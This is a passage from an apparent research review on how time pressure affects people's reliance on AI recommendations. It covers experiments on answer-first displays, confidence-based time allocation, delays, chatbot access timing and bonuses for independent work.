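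In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning missile strikes asked the automation for help more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. If reliance is measured by the number of requests, this counts as an increase, even if people examined every answer as carefully as before.

### Which differences between the experiments matter

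The table compares the experiments with results on reliance, including those from earlier sections. It omits Salatino and colleagues, who do not report agreement with the AI, and Rieger and Manzey, whose results described above concern only accuracy.

| Experiment | Who answered first | What the time pressure affected | How often the AI was right | With less time, people... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
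| Rastogi and colleagues | AI | The whole case | 58% | accepted more reversed predictions |
| Swaroop and colleagues (AI-first display) | AI | The whole case, through timers without a deadline | 60% (best answer) | accepted more flawed answers |
| Hua and colleagues | Person | Viewing | 92% | switched to the AI's answer more often |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Person, two weeks earlier | Viewing and answering | Varied by image | moved further towards the AI |
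| Rice and colleagues | Probably AI | Time to evaluate the advice | High or low | depended more on the aid |
| Rieger and colleagues | AI | The whole case | 85% | showed no sign of greater dependence |
| Cao and colleagues | Person | Revision | Not compared here | followed the AI less |
| Haduong and Smith | Person | The whole case, through the bonus | 50% | accepted less right and, in some groups, more wrong advice |

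The best-supported explanation is which stage researchers shorten, the first answer or the revision, because Cao and colleagues varied both within one experiment and found different effects. Hua and colleagues' result fits this explanation, since they limited only the viewing time and found more switching. When a limit covers both stages, a worse first answer may push people towards the AI while a rushed revision holds them back. This could explain why Haduong and Smith found no general move towards the AI, but it is conjecture. Cao and colleagues' experiment is the only one in the table that shortened the revision by itself, so the reversal needs replication.

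Reliance rose under time pressure whether the person or the AI answered first. It is unclear whether the order affects the size of the rise. Swaroop and colleagues found a larger increase when the AI's recommendation appeared first, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Rieger and Manzey's accuracy results are weak evidence for the opposite, because their aid protected hurried people's accuracy only when they inspected the bag first. The order may matter mainly because time pressure can cut a revision short only when people answer before seeing the recommendation.

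Rice and colleagues varied the aid's accuracy directly and give good evidence that accuracy determines whether extra reliance helps or harms. There is much less evidence that accuracy determines whether reliance rises at all. People relied more under time pressure on AIs that were right 58% and 92% of the time, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign of a rise with an AI that was right 85% of the time. People's beliefs about the AI may matter more than its actual accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues overstated their AI's accuracy to participants, Hua and colleagues gave the true figure, and Haduong and Smith gave no figure.

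Extra time should matter most when it allows a check that the shorter limit prevents. Having ten seconds instead of five should make little difference if a check takes three seconds or a full minute, because people could finish it under both limits or under neither. Rastogi and colleagues provide the best support, since extra time helped their participants only with predictions that contradicted the facts on the screen. Tunstall and Rice's result for easy targets is also consistent with this explanation. The luggage experiment fits less well. Someone who spent half a second on each part of the bag could search all of it in ten seconds but not in five, so the limit should have mattered. People may have been willing to decide after a partial search, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a change.

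A time limit can affect people without being a hard deadline. Swaroop and colleagues raised overreliance with timers that had no consequences, and Haduong and Smith's participants rushed even though they usually had ten seconds to spare. None of these experiments compares a timer, a deadline and a disappearing image with the same number of seconds, so any claim that one of them increases reliance on the AI more than the others is a guess.

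Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) have registered a trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, in which a planned 400 participants will count objects with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. The trial varies the penalty for errors but gives everyone a fixed time per task, so it will not isolate the effect of a shorter limit. It will record separately whether participants look at a recommendation and whether they insert it with an autofill button, which most of these experiments do not do.

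In some experiments, the same people work both with and without time pressure, so hurried habits can carry over and hide part of the effect. This could have weakened the results of Haduong and Smith, whose participants worked under the three payment schemes in random order. It cannot explain why Rieger and colleagues found no increase, because they assigned each person to a single time limit.

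## Giving more time to the cases the AI is unsure of

Checking can only correct an error if the AI has made one, so when time is limited, it seems sensible to take time from cases where the AI is probably right and give it to cases where it may well be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues turned this idea into a rule for dividing a fixed total amount of time among cases, and tested it on 479 people. The rule did not raise overall accuracy. People caught noticeably more of the AI's errors only when they also saw how confident the AI was.

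### When extra time pays

On a yes/no question, a person who sees the AI's answer can end up right in two ways, by agreeing with a right answer or by disagreeing with a wrong one. Rastogi and colleagues write this as:

expected accuracy = A_right × c + (1 − A_wrong) × (1 − c)

Here c is the chance that the AI is right, and A_right is the share of right AI answers that the person accepts. A_wrong is the share of wrong AI answers that the person accepts, or the overreliance rate.

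Suppose extra time lowers people's agreement with the AI's wrong answers from 0.60 to 0.45, but also lowers their agreement with its right answers from 0.90 to 0.88. If the AI is right 60% of the time, their accuracy rises from 0.700 to 0.748. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls from 0.850 to 0.847, because the AI makes so few errors that the extra ones people catch are outnumbered by the extra right answers they reject.

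The break-even point depends only on the two drops. If extra time lowers agreement with wrong answers by W and with right answers by R, it helps whenever c is below W / (W + R). In the example this is 0.15 / 0.17, or about 0.88.

If extra time lowers both rates equally, the break-even point is 0.5. An AI's confidence in its chosen answer to a yes/no question is never below 0.5, so if the AI is well calibrated (right as often as its confidence implies), extra time would not help in any case. To help, extra time has to make people better at telling right advice from wrong, and not just more willing to disagree.

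The formula also weights all mistakes equally. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, W counts tenfold and the break-even point in the example rises from 0.88 to about 0.99. Someone screening for cancer might then want extra time even on cases where the AI is right 98% of the time.

### The rule and its budget

Nobody knows the true value of c for a single case, so Rastogi and colleagues use the AI's confidence instead. They split cases into low-confidence and high-confidence groups. They give each high-confidence case the minimum time and divide the remaining time among the low-confidence cases.

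The rule is optimal if more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. Moving a second from a high-confidence case to a low-confidence one then cannot reduce accuracy on either, so we can repeat the move until every high-confidence case gets only the minimum time.

The argument for this approach depends almost entirely on its assumption about how time affects accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues defend the assumption by imagining a person with no time, who can only accept the AI's answer and so is exactly as accurate as the AI. As she gets more time, she relies more on her own judgement. This makes her more accurate on the low-confidence cases if she is better than the AI at them, and less accurate on the high-confidence cases if she is worse.

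The second half of the assumption is stronger than the rule needs. In the worked example, an AI that is right 85% of the time is below the break-even point, so extra time would still raise accuracy by about half a point. But the time would be better spent on cases where the AI is right 60% of the time, where it would add nearly five points.

Diminishing returns are a bigger problem. If people can read a case properly in 18 seconds, another seven seconds add little and might help more on a high-confidence case that gets only ten. The assumption that high-confidence cases never gain from extra time rules this out.

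Rastogi and colleagues chose 25 seconds for each low-confidence case and 10 for each of the others. There were 20 of each, so the total was 700 seconds and the average was 17.5. If the AI were rarely unsure, the same total would allow much more time for each low-confidence case. With eight such cases out of 40, and still 10 seconds for each of the others, each low-confidence case could get 47.5 seconds. With 32, each would get only about 19, hardly more than under an equal split.

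### A test on 40 students

The task was again to predict whether students would pass a class. This time Rastogi and colleagues withheld three important facts from the AI: weekly study hours, time spent out with friends, and extra educational support. Participants could see all three, so they had a chance of correcting the AI. The researchers again told them that the AI was 85% accurate, although it was right on only 60% of the 40 test cases.

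The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 85 to 109. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per case. The other four saw the AI's answer first. One of these had 17.5 seconds for every case, one had either 10 or 25 seconds at random, and two had the time that the rule prescribed. One of the two groups under the rule also saw a label giving the AI's confidence as "low" or "high".

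The AI was right on 70% of its high-confidence cases, which leaves six errors there and ten among the low-confidence cases. We can work out how people did on the other 30 cases from these counts and the reported percentages.

| Group | Seconds per case | Right on the 10 low-confidence AI errors | Right on the other 30 cases | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
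| Constant time | 17.5 | 36.4% | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 69.4% | 61.1% |
| Confidence-based time | 25 if low, 10 if high | 37.5% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Confidence-based time and label | 25 if low, 10 if high | 43.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% |

When every case got the same amount of time, the AI's help lowered people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points on the ten cases where it was wrong with low confidence, and raised it by 8 points on the other 30. Overall, people did about as well with the AI as without it.

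The time rule alone recovered 1.1 of the 25 lost points. Rastogi and colleagues' test statistics imply a standard error of about 3 points for this gain, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the gain is much smaller than the 7.5 points that 7.5 extra seconds would add if the trend in their first experiment held. In that experiment, extra time helped with predictions that the researchers had reversed, whereas the errors here were the AI's own.

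People who had no AI got 61.8% of these cases right, against 37.5% for people with the AI and the time rule. This comparison is more informative because both groups had 25 seconds on these cases, so a lack of time can't explain the gap.

Adding the label brought the recovery to 7.4 points, a little over a quarter of the loss. The label group did significantly better on these errors than the other three AI groups combined (p = 0.003, apparently from a one-sided test). Compared with constant time, the average person in the label group got about 0.7 more answers right on the ten low-confidence errors but about 0.6 fewer on the other 30 cases. The drop on the other cases may be due to chance, but it fits a pattern Collins noticed across all the groups: people who followed fewer wrong recommendations also followed fewer right ones.

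### Why the label may have mattered more than the time

If people deferred to the AI reasonably, it makes sense that extra time alone had so little effect. As in the earlier example, a participant who trusts the 85% figure should accept the AI's answer even with evidence of 3:1 against it. Suppose she then sees the label "low" and takes it to mean that the AI is right about 60% of the time. The odds for its answer fall from 17:3 to 3:2. Combined with her own evidence, they become 1:2, so she should override the AI even though she has learned nothing more about the student.

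However, no group saw the label without the time rule, and Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. The label alone might have produced the whole effect, or people might have needed the extra seconds to act on it. A sixth group with the label and a constant 17.5 seconds would have helped to settle this.

Other experiments suggest that confidence labels can work on their own, but not reliably. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people used an AI first without seeing its confidence level and then with it. Once they could see it, they followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and the quality of its explanation mattered more.

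The form of the label matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested different ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's text. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more without helping them detect its errors. A single label for the whole answer, which is closer to what Rastogi and colleagues used, lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

People may also spend more time on the cases the AI is unsure of without any rule, if they know how confident it is. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true. Participants saw an AI's probability that each statement was true and had no fixed time per statement. They spent about 40% less time when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it put the probability at 50%. Rastogi and colleagues' participants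 could not adjust their time this way because they had to wait out the allotted time on every case. Where workers have a quota for a whole batch, showing them the AI's confidence might therefore achieve much of what a time rule is meant to do.

### Less agreement than expected on confident answers

People under the time rule agreed with 84% of the AI's high-confidence answers, compared with about 88% in the constant-time and random-time groups, although the rule was also supposed to help by keeping agreement high on these cases. They accepted only 86% of the high-confidence answers that were right.

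Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the rule taught people to distrust the AI. People had time to examine the AI's answers closely only when the AI was unsure, so they may have concluded that it was worse than it was. The label seems to have reduced this effect, perhaps because it told people why some cases got more time.

Another possible explanation is that people with only 10 seconds may have misread easy cases and disagreed with the AI by accident. If so, people in the random-time group should have agreed with the AI less on high-confidence cases when they had 10 seconds than when they had 25, but Rastogi and colleagues report only the average of the two. In their first experiment, disagreement on ordinary cases did not vary with the time limit, which is evidence against this explanation.

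### Confident errors

The AI was right on 14 of its 20 high-confidence cases (70%) and 10 of the 20 others (50%). The researchers had spread the test cases evenly across the AI's predicted probabilities, so a well-calibrated AI would have been right on roughly 87% and 62%. With so few cases, some of the shortfall could be bad luck, but the AI was probably overconfident.

This matters because 70% is well below the break-even point of 88% in the worked example. With the agreement rates from that example, the longer time limit would add 6.5 points of accuracy on cases where the AI is right half the time and 3.1 points on cases where it is right 70% of the time. Giving all the long slots to the low-confidence group would therefore raise overall accuracy by less than one point compared with assigning them at random. Rastogi and colleagues would probably not have detected a benefit this small,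 even if people had responded to time exactly as the example assumes.

An AI's confidence can be badly calibrated, or it can fail to rank cases by how likely the AI is to be right. An AI that reports 95% and is right 75% of the time is badly calibrated, but its confidence may still rank the cases correctly. A manager who wants to give more time to the least certain half needs only that ranking. If an AI instead reports 60% on every case and is right on 60% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the manager choose which cases need more time. Calibration becomes essential when the manager has to decide how little time is safe for a high-confidence case.

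*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) defines an AI's "metacognitive sensitivity" as how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper shows mathematically that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI if that AI has higher metacognitive sensitivity. It also reports an experiment in which higher sensitivity improved people's decisions.

Even a well-calibrated AI makes some confident errors, and giving more time to the cases it is unsure of leaves people the least time to catch them. This probably did little harm in Rastogi and colleagues' task. People who had 25 seconds and no AI got only 29.8% of the cases the AI got confidently wrong right, so the facts on the screen must have misled them too.

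The harm would be greater if people could spot the confident errors with enough time. The evidence that more time helps comes from the reversed predictions in the first experiment. The AI's predicted probability in those cases was between 0.6 and 0.8, and the cut-off for high confidence in the second experiment was 0.75, so the rule would have given people only ten seconds on some of them.

An AI may also make confident errors on unusual cases, meaning those unlike its training data. *Warnings and Endorsements* hypothesises that people don't allow for this and adjust the AI's predictions by similar amounts on typical and unusual cases. Measuring how unusual each case is, as well as how confident the AI is, could therefore help decide where people should spend time.

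### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

Rastogi and colleagues point out that the minimum time would ideally be zero under their rule, which means the AI would decide the high-confidence cases alone. They kept it above zero in case the AI's confidence was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in a second experiment. Each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies. The averages below count statements that the AI decided alone as zero seconds.

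| Policy | Accuracy | Seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48.3 |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 44.6 |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20.0 |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its individual probabilities | 74.7% | 16.0 |

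The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Letting it decide the cases it was confident about produced the best accuracy and took less than half as much of people's time. In the fourth policy, "confident" meant that the AI put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. On those statements, people would have done better to accept the AI's answer. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgement was useful there.

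The three-level policy did as well as the exact probability, which suggests that coarse labels like "low" and "high" lose little. But everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw something about its confidence, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a label either.

Agarwal and colleagues did not use the time they saved to give people longer on the statements they still decided. People decided a little under half of the statements and spent about 44 seconds on each, roughly as long as when they decided everything. With the original time budget, they could have spent more than a minute and a half on each. Giving them that extra time would be the closest match to the idea behind the time rule, but none of these experiments tested whether it would have made them more accurate.

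Such a rule may help less as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024 with GPT-4o, and later combined their measurements of human accuracy with predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of the statements. The best policy would still send 13.9% of them to people, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, because people would be just slightly better than Sol on most of those statements.

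Researchers have studied a similar division of labour in breast cancer screening. The AI decides alone when it is confident that a mammogram is normal or that the woman needs further tests, and two radiologists read the rest. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports a test on more than 41,000 past mammograms. The strategy would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38% while keeping recall and cancer detection rates about the same.

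According to the trade publication Healthcare in Europe, the AI would have missed one cancer that the original screening found, in a 52-year-old woman. Under the ordinary procedure, two radiologists scored her scan and an arbitration led to her recall. Under the hybrid strategy, no radiologist would have looked at it. Missing one cancer may be acceptable given the time saved, especially if radiologists use that time well, but even a short look at such a case would have left some chance of catching the cancer.

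This study used old scans, so it also cannot show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every scan they received was difficult for the AI. They might read more slowly or trust the AI less, as Rastogi and colleagues' participants may have done. A researcher quoted by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) expects that some women may eventually go home without a radiologist seeing their scans, but added, "We're not there yet".

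### Dividing time within a case and checking the AI's confidence

Extra time on an uncertain case can be wasted if people don't know which part of it to check. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of the evidence, and directs the human reviewer to the ones the AI is least certain about. For example, a reviewer might skip the experimental design and spend all her time checking whether the evidence supports the claims.

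*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to long texts written by a language model. Its tool groups doubtful passages, ranks them by how much attention they deserve, and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen participants who could make only a limited number of checks used them more efficiently with this tool than with a plain confidence cue. The study tested the ranking and explanations together, so we don't know which helped.

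All these methods depend on knowing where the AI is likely to be wrong. An organisation can estimate this by comparing a sample of the AI's answers with human judgements, instead of relying on the AI's own confidence. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses expert evaluations to decide which AI answers an organisation can release and which it should pass to an expert, while limiting the error rate among the released answers. As a rough guide to how many answers to check, if an expert reviews 60 randomly chosen high-confidence answers and finds no errors, the true error rate among all high-confidence answers is probably below 5%.

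Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, estimate averages, such as the typical answer to a survey question, by combining cheap AI predictions with costly human responses. They learn where the AI is unreliable as they spend the budget for human responses. A question's difficulty is the variation that the AI's prediction leaves unexplained. When questions are equally important and cost the same, the best number of human responses to each is proportional to the square root of its difficulty. On a survey of 68 questions, difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239, so the hardest question should get about three times as many human responses as the easiest.

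This is much less extreme than giving the easy cases the minimum, because each additional response to the same question adds less than the one before. If the same is true of extra seconds on a case, a graded time rule may work better than a choice between 10 and 25 seconds, though the gains could be small. Ye and colleagues' method matched the precision of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer human responses in simulations, but with at most 4.5% fewer on the real survey.

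Auditors who carry out these checks can also anchor on the AI's answers. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of its high-confidence answers, and auditors who see those answers as they work accept 60% of the errors. They will then find errors in only 4% of the answers. A manager who relies on that figure may cut the time for high-confidence cases further, giving people even less chance to notice the errors the auditors missed. Auditors therefore need enough time, and at least some of them should judge each case before they see the AI's answer.

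## Other ways to restore checking when time is short

Auditors who judge a case before they see the AI's answer are using an answer-first display. Researchers have tried the same display with the people who make the original decisions. They have also delayed the AI's answer, matched the display to the person, and paid people for working without the AI. Most of these methods take extra seconds, which people under time pressure can least spare, yet much of the evidence comes from people who had no time limit.

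### Making people wait for the AI's answer

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) suggested in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* that when an algorithm advises on an important decision, such as whether to grant someone parole, a slower response might be better than the fast one designers usually want. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), gives more detail. In simple visual recognition tasks, people followed a good algorithm more when it was slow, and a bad algorithm somewhat less, which is what better checking should produce. Interviews suggested that they often spent the wait thinking about the task and comparing their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

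A slow response can also change trust for reasons unrelated to checking. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic but not human predictions* reports that people take a slow answer as a sign of effort, but give only humans credit for it because they think prediction is easy for algorithms. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may instead assume a slow system gives better answers and trust it too much.

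Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested a delay alongside two other "cognitive forcing functions". The term comes from medicine, where it covers checklists, diagnostic time-outs and other interruptions that push people to think at the moment of decision. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals because it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others had one of three forcing designs:

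- A 30-second wait, during which the screen said that the AI was processing the image.
- An answer-first display.
- A button that they had to click to see the suggestion.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time if they saw it at once and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The forcing designs raised the share of correct choices on those meals from 8% to 27%. People without an AI chose correctly on 49% of the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's errors.

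Across all the meals, though, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forcing design and 56% without one. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals the AI got right. The AI got three times as many meals right as wrong, so this loss cancelled most of the gain on the meals it got wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs. This matters when time is short, because a button takes one click while the wait adds 30 seconds. That is a large addition to sessions that averaged 15 minutes for 26 meals, or about 35 seconds per meal, including questionnaires.

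The participants had no deadline. With one, the wait would have left them less time to weigh the suggestion. Someone with 40 seconds per meal would have had only ten left when the AI's answer appeared. Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to weigh a suggestion follow it less often, so a delay under a deadline might reduce overreliance just by leaving people no time to change their minds.

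Forcing people to think may also help some more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. On the meals the AI got wrong, a complete answer required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking more improved from 2% to 11% on complete answers. The others improved only from 3% to 6%, which could easily be chance. But both groups got much better at choosing the ingredient, the first improving from 8% to 29% and the second from 9% to 26%. So the less motivated participants did notice more of the AI's mistakes but had trouble working out the best alternative.

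### Answering before the AI's answer appears

An answer-first display protects people's first answers from the AI's errors, but people still have to decide what to do when the AI contradicts them. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured both steps in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence. Participants rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the third case, a fictitious AI contradicted the witnesses.

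Half of the participants rated each case themselves and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating. The other half did these steps in the opposite order. In the third case, the AI's rating was wrong. When participants rated this case themselves, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had just seen it. But when they confirmed or modified the AI's rating, only 43.2% of the answer-first group were right, compared with 34.2% of the AI-first group, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26).

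Only 10 of 74 people in the answer-first group (14%) and 15 of 76 in the AI-first group (20%) accepted the AI's wrong rating. The AI never gave a rating of "medium", so everyone who was neither right nor in agreement with the AI must have chosen it. This included 32 people in the answer-first group and 35 in the AI-first group. The wrong rating therefore shifted more people partway, to "medium", than all the way to the AI's rating. An experimenter who counted only accepted errors would have reported low overreliance and missed most of the anchoring.

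The screen design may have contributed to this. People in the answer-first group had to confirm or modify the AI's rating, not their own, so to keep their first answer they had to click "modify" and enter it again. They might have kept more of their right answers if the screen had left those answers in place and prompted them to consider whether the AI had given them a reason to change.

A second experiment, with 260 people and clearer witness statements, gave a similar result. The AI was wrong on three of the nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had not seen the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, and those who had seen it put it at 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. Yet when people confirmed or modified the AI's wrong ratings, 31.3% of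 the answer-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group got all three cases right.

Agudo and colleagues suggest having a person decide first, the AI point out possible mistakes, and a third party settle any disagreement. This would preserve the person's first answer, which the answer-first display had improved. But if the AI were wrong on a third of cases, even a person who judged every case correctly would disagree with it on that third, and each disagreement would take up the third party's time. Agudo and colleagues set no time limits in their experiments and did not report how long people took.

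Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, did measure time, and their participants were professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings for the eleven radiologists with an AI-first display and 89% for the eight with an answer-first display.

The clearest results are for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. When the AI was wrong about these, people were right more often with the answer-first display (66%) than with the AI-first display (62%). When the AI was right, they were right less often with the answer-first display (94% versus 96%).

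By the break-even formula from the previous section, that exchange is worthwhile only if the AI is right on less than two-thirds of findings (4 / (4 + 2)). This AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the answer-first display would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. But with so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance.

The radiologists with the answer-first display also rarely changed their first diagnoses. They revised 70 of 10,560, which was about 5% of the ones that disagreed with the AI. They seem to have resisted the AI's errors mostly by keeping their own answers rather than by examining the AI's answers more closely.

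The order of display mattered less for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 67% of the time with the AI-first display and 65% with the answer-first display. For other flagged findings, the rates were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues looked at this split only after seeing the main results. They suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings with either display.

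The average time per X-ray was about 190 seconds with either display, but the experiment could easily have missed an extra half-minute per X-ray with the answer-first display. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute and the slowest more than six, and the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 42 seconds.

The answer-first display may add much time only when people are in a hurry. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles, it added 3 seconds per puzzle without timers and 14 seconds with them. People with plenty of time may work through a case whichever display they have, while hurried people can skip some of that work if the AI's answer is already on the screen.

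### Matching the display to the person

If an answer-first display takes extra time, it makes sense to use it only for people who need it. Swaroop and colleagues explored this idea with data from the participants who had timers and saw a random mixture of displays. They classed these participants as heavy or light reliers based on how often they accepted flawed recommendations.

On hard puzzles, heavy reliers averaged 55% with the AI-first display and 70% with the answer-first display. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same with both and were faster with the AI-first display. Light reliers did not score significantly better with the answer-first display on either kind of puzzle, and it usually slowed them down. They probably had less to gain, since light reliers in the team's 2025 experiment already rejected most wrong recommendations.

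People in the mixed group took an average of 66 seconds per puzzle with the answer-first display and 43 with the AI-first display. These averages include light reliers and easy puzzles, so the extra time heavy reliers needed for hard puzzles may have been more or less than 23 seconds.

The 15-point improvement is promising but uncertain. The mixed group with timers had fewer than 50 people. If half of them were heavy reliers and each saw about four hard puzzles with each display, there would be only 80 or 90 answers per display. With that many answers, the improvement is roughly twice its standard error. The researchers were also exploring the data for patterns instead of testing a prediction.

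The method of dividing people could also exaggerate the benefit. Someone who accepts a flawed recommendation on an AI-first puzzle lowers their score for that display and is more likely to be classed as a heavy relier. If Swaroop and colleagues used the same answers to classify people and to compare the displays, heavy reliers would do badly with the AI-first display partly because accepting its flawed recommendations put them in that group. It would be better to classify people on their first ten minutes and compare the displays on the next ten.

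That test should be possible, because people who relied heavily on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the second ten as well. Questionnaires would be less useful, because measures of personality, enjoyment of thinking and self-rated performance under time pressure were at best marginally related to reliance.

A workplace that wanted to personalise its display would first have to test people on cases with known answers to find out who accepts the AI's errors. Speed is a possible substitute, since Swaroop and colleagues report that people who relied heavily on the AI answered faster. But their correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 are too weak to be significant in a sample of this size, so the strength of the link is unclear. Slowing down everyone who works fast would also slow down people who are fast because they are good at the job.

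### Access to a chatbot late in the task

When work is one long task instead of a series of short cases, people can use an AI at different stages. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied when people could use a chatbot and how much time they had.

The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused. They read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability and wrote an essay justifying their decision, in either 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot without a time limit had taken about 20 minutes. Some participants could use a GPT-4o-based chatbot with access to all the documents for the first third of the task. Others could use it throughout, only in the final third, or not at all.

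Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each assessment of a source's trustworthiness. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

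People who had only ten minutes and got the chatbot late scored significantly lower than people who had it from the start, and no better than people who never had it. They had the chatbot for three minutes and 20 seconds. In that time they added an average of only 0.68 arguments, and 38% reported being unable to use it effectively.

With 30 minutes, the order reversed, although none of the differences between individual groups was significant on its own. Late access also made essays more balanced. The average gap between arguments for one side and the other was 3.42 for people with late access and 4.41 for people without a chatbot. Both groups made about the same number of arguments in total. Several participants who had argued only against the offer used the chatbot to add points in its favour.

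The experiment also suggests that extra time does less to restore independent thinking when people have the chatbot from the start. Having 30 minutes instead of 10 raised scores by 3.9 points with late access and 3.0 without a chatbot, but by only 1.2 with continuous access and 0.7 with early access. People who had the chatbot from the start came up with hardly any more arguments of their own in the extra time, while the other groups added about two each.

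Selective search fits better than a lack of time to adjust away from the chatbot's view, because the additional 20 minutes should have helped people who had only run out of time. People who start with the chatbot's account may stop looking for what it left out, and those given more time looked at few additional documents while writing. But the experiment kept them on the task until time ran out, so they may have looked at few simply because they felt that the essay was finished.

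Zhi and colleagues never found the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their own testing, so their participants had few if any AI errors to catch. The essay score also rises with the number of valid arguments, which a chatbot can list quickly. The advantage of early access in a ten-minute task might therefore disappear if some of the chatbot's arguments were wrong.

### Paying people to work independently

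Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that people sometimes accept AI errors because checking does not pay. In their model, a person follows the AI whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the AI's and the person's chances of being right, λ is the cost of the effort of solving a case, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose someone earns 6 pence for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and would pay a penny to avoid the effort. If she is right 75% of the time on her own, she should follow any AI that is right at least 58% of the time, even one less accurate than she is. When she has a total time limit for a batch of cases, λ also includes what she could have earned on the cases she will not reach.

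The researchers tested whether a bonus could offset this cost. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each one, people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. They could accept the answer or go to another screen, where it was no longer visible, and solve the image themselves. There were three pay schemes, all with the same maximum total:

- **No bonus:** 6 pence for each right answer.
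- **Fixed bonus:** 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 pence if the person had chosen to solve the image.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3 pence for each right answer, plus 6 pence if the person had chosen to solve an image on which the AI had low confidence.

The fixed bonus is too large for the person in the example. If the AI were always right, accepting its answer would earn her 3 pence. Solving the image herself would earn an average of 4.5 pence, or 3.5 after subtracting 1 pence for her effort, so she should solve every image even though this makes her less accurate.

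People accepted the AI's answer without solving the image 51% of the time with no bonus, 13% with the fixed bonus and 20% with the targeted one. These averages give extra weight to people who behaved consistently. Averaging the reported rates for the three types of image, with ten images of each type, still shows a large drop, from 48% with no bonus to 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

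However, some people who chose to solve an image just entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Holstein and colleagues report that people chose to solve but gave the AI's answer 17% of the time with no bonus, 45% with the fixed bonus and 32% with the targeted one. Not all of this was copying, because anyone who solves an image correctly will match the AI whenever it is right. But several participants wrote that they had copied the AI's answer for the money.

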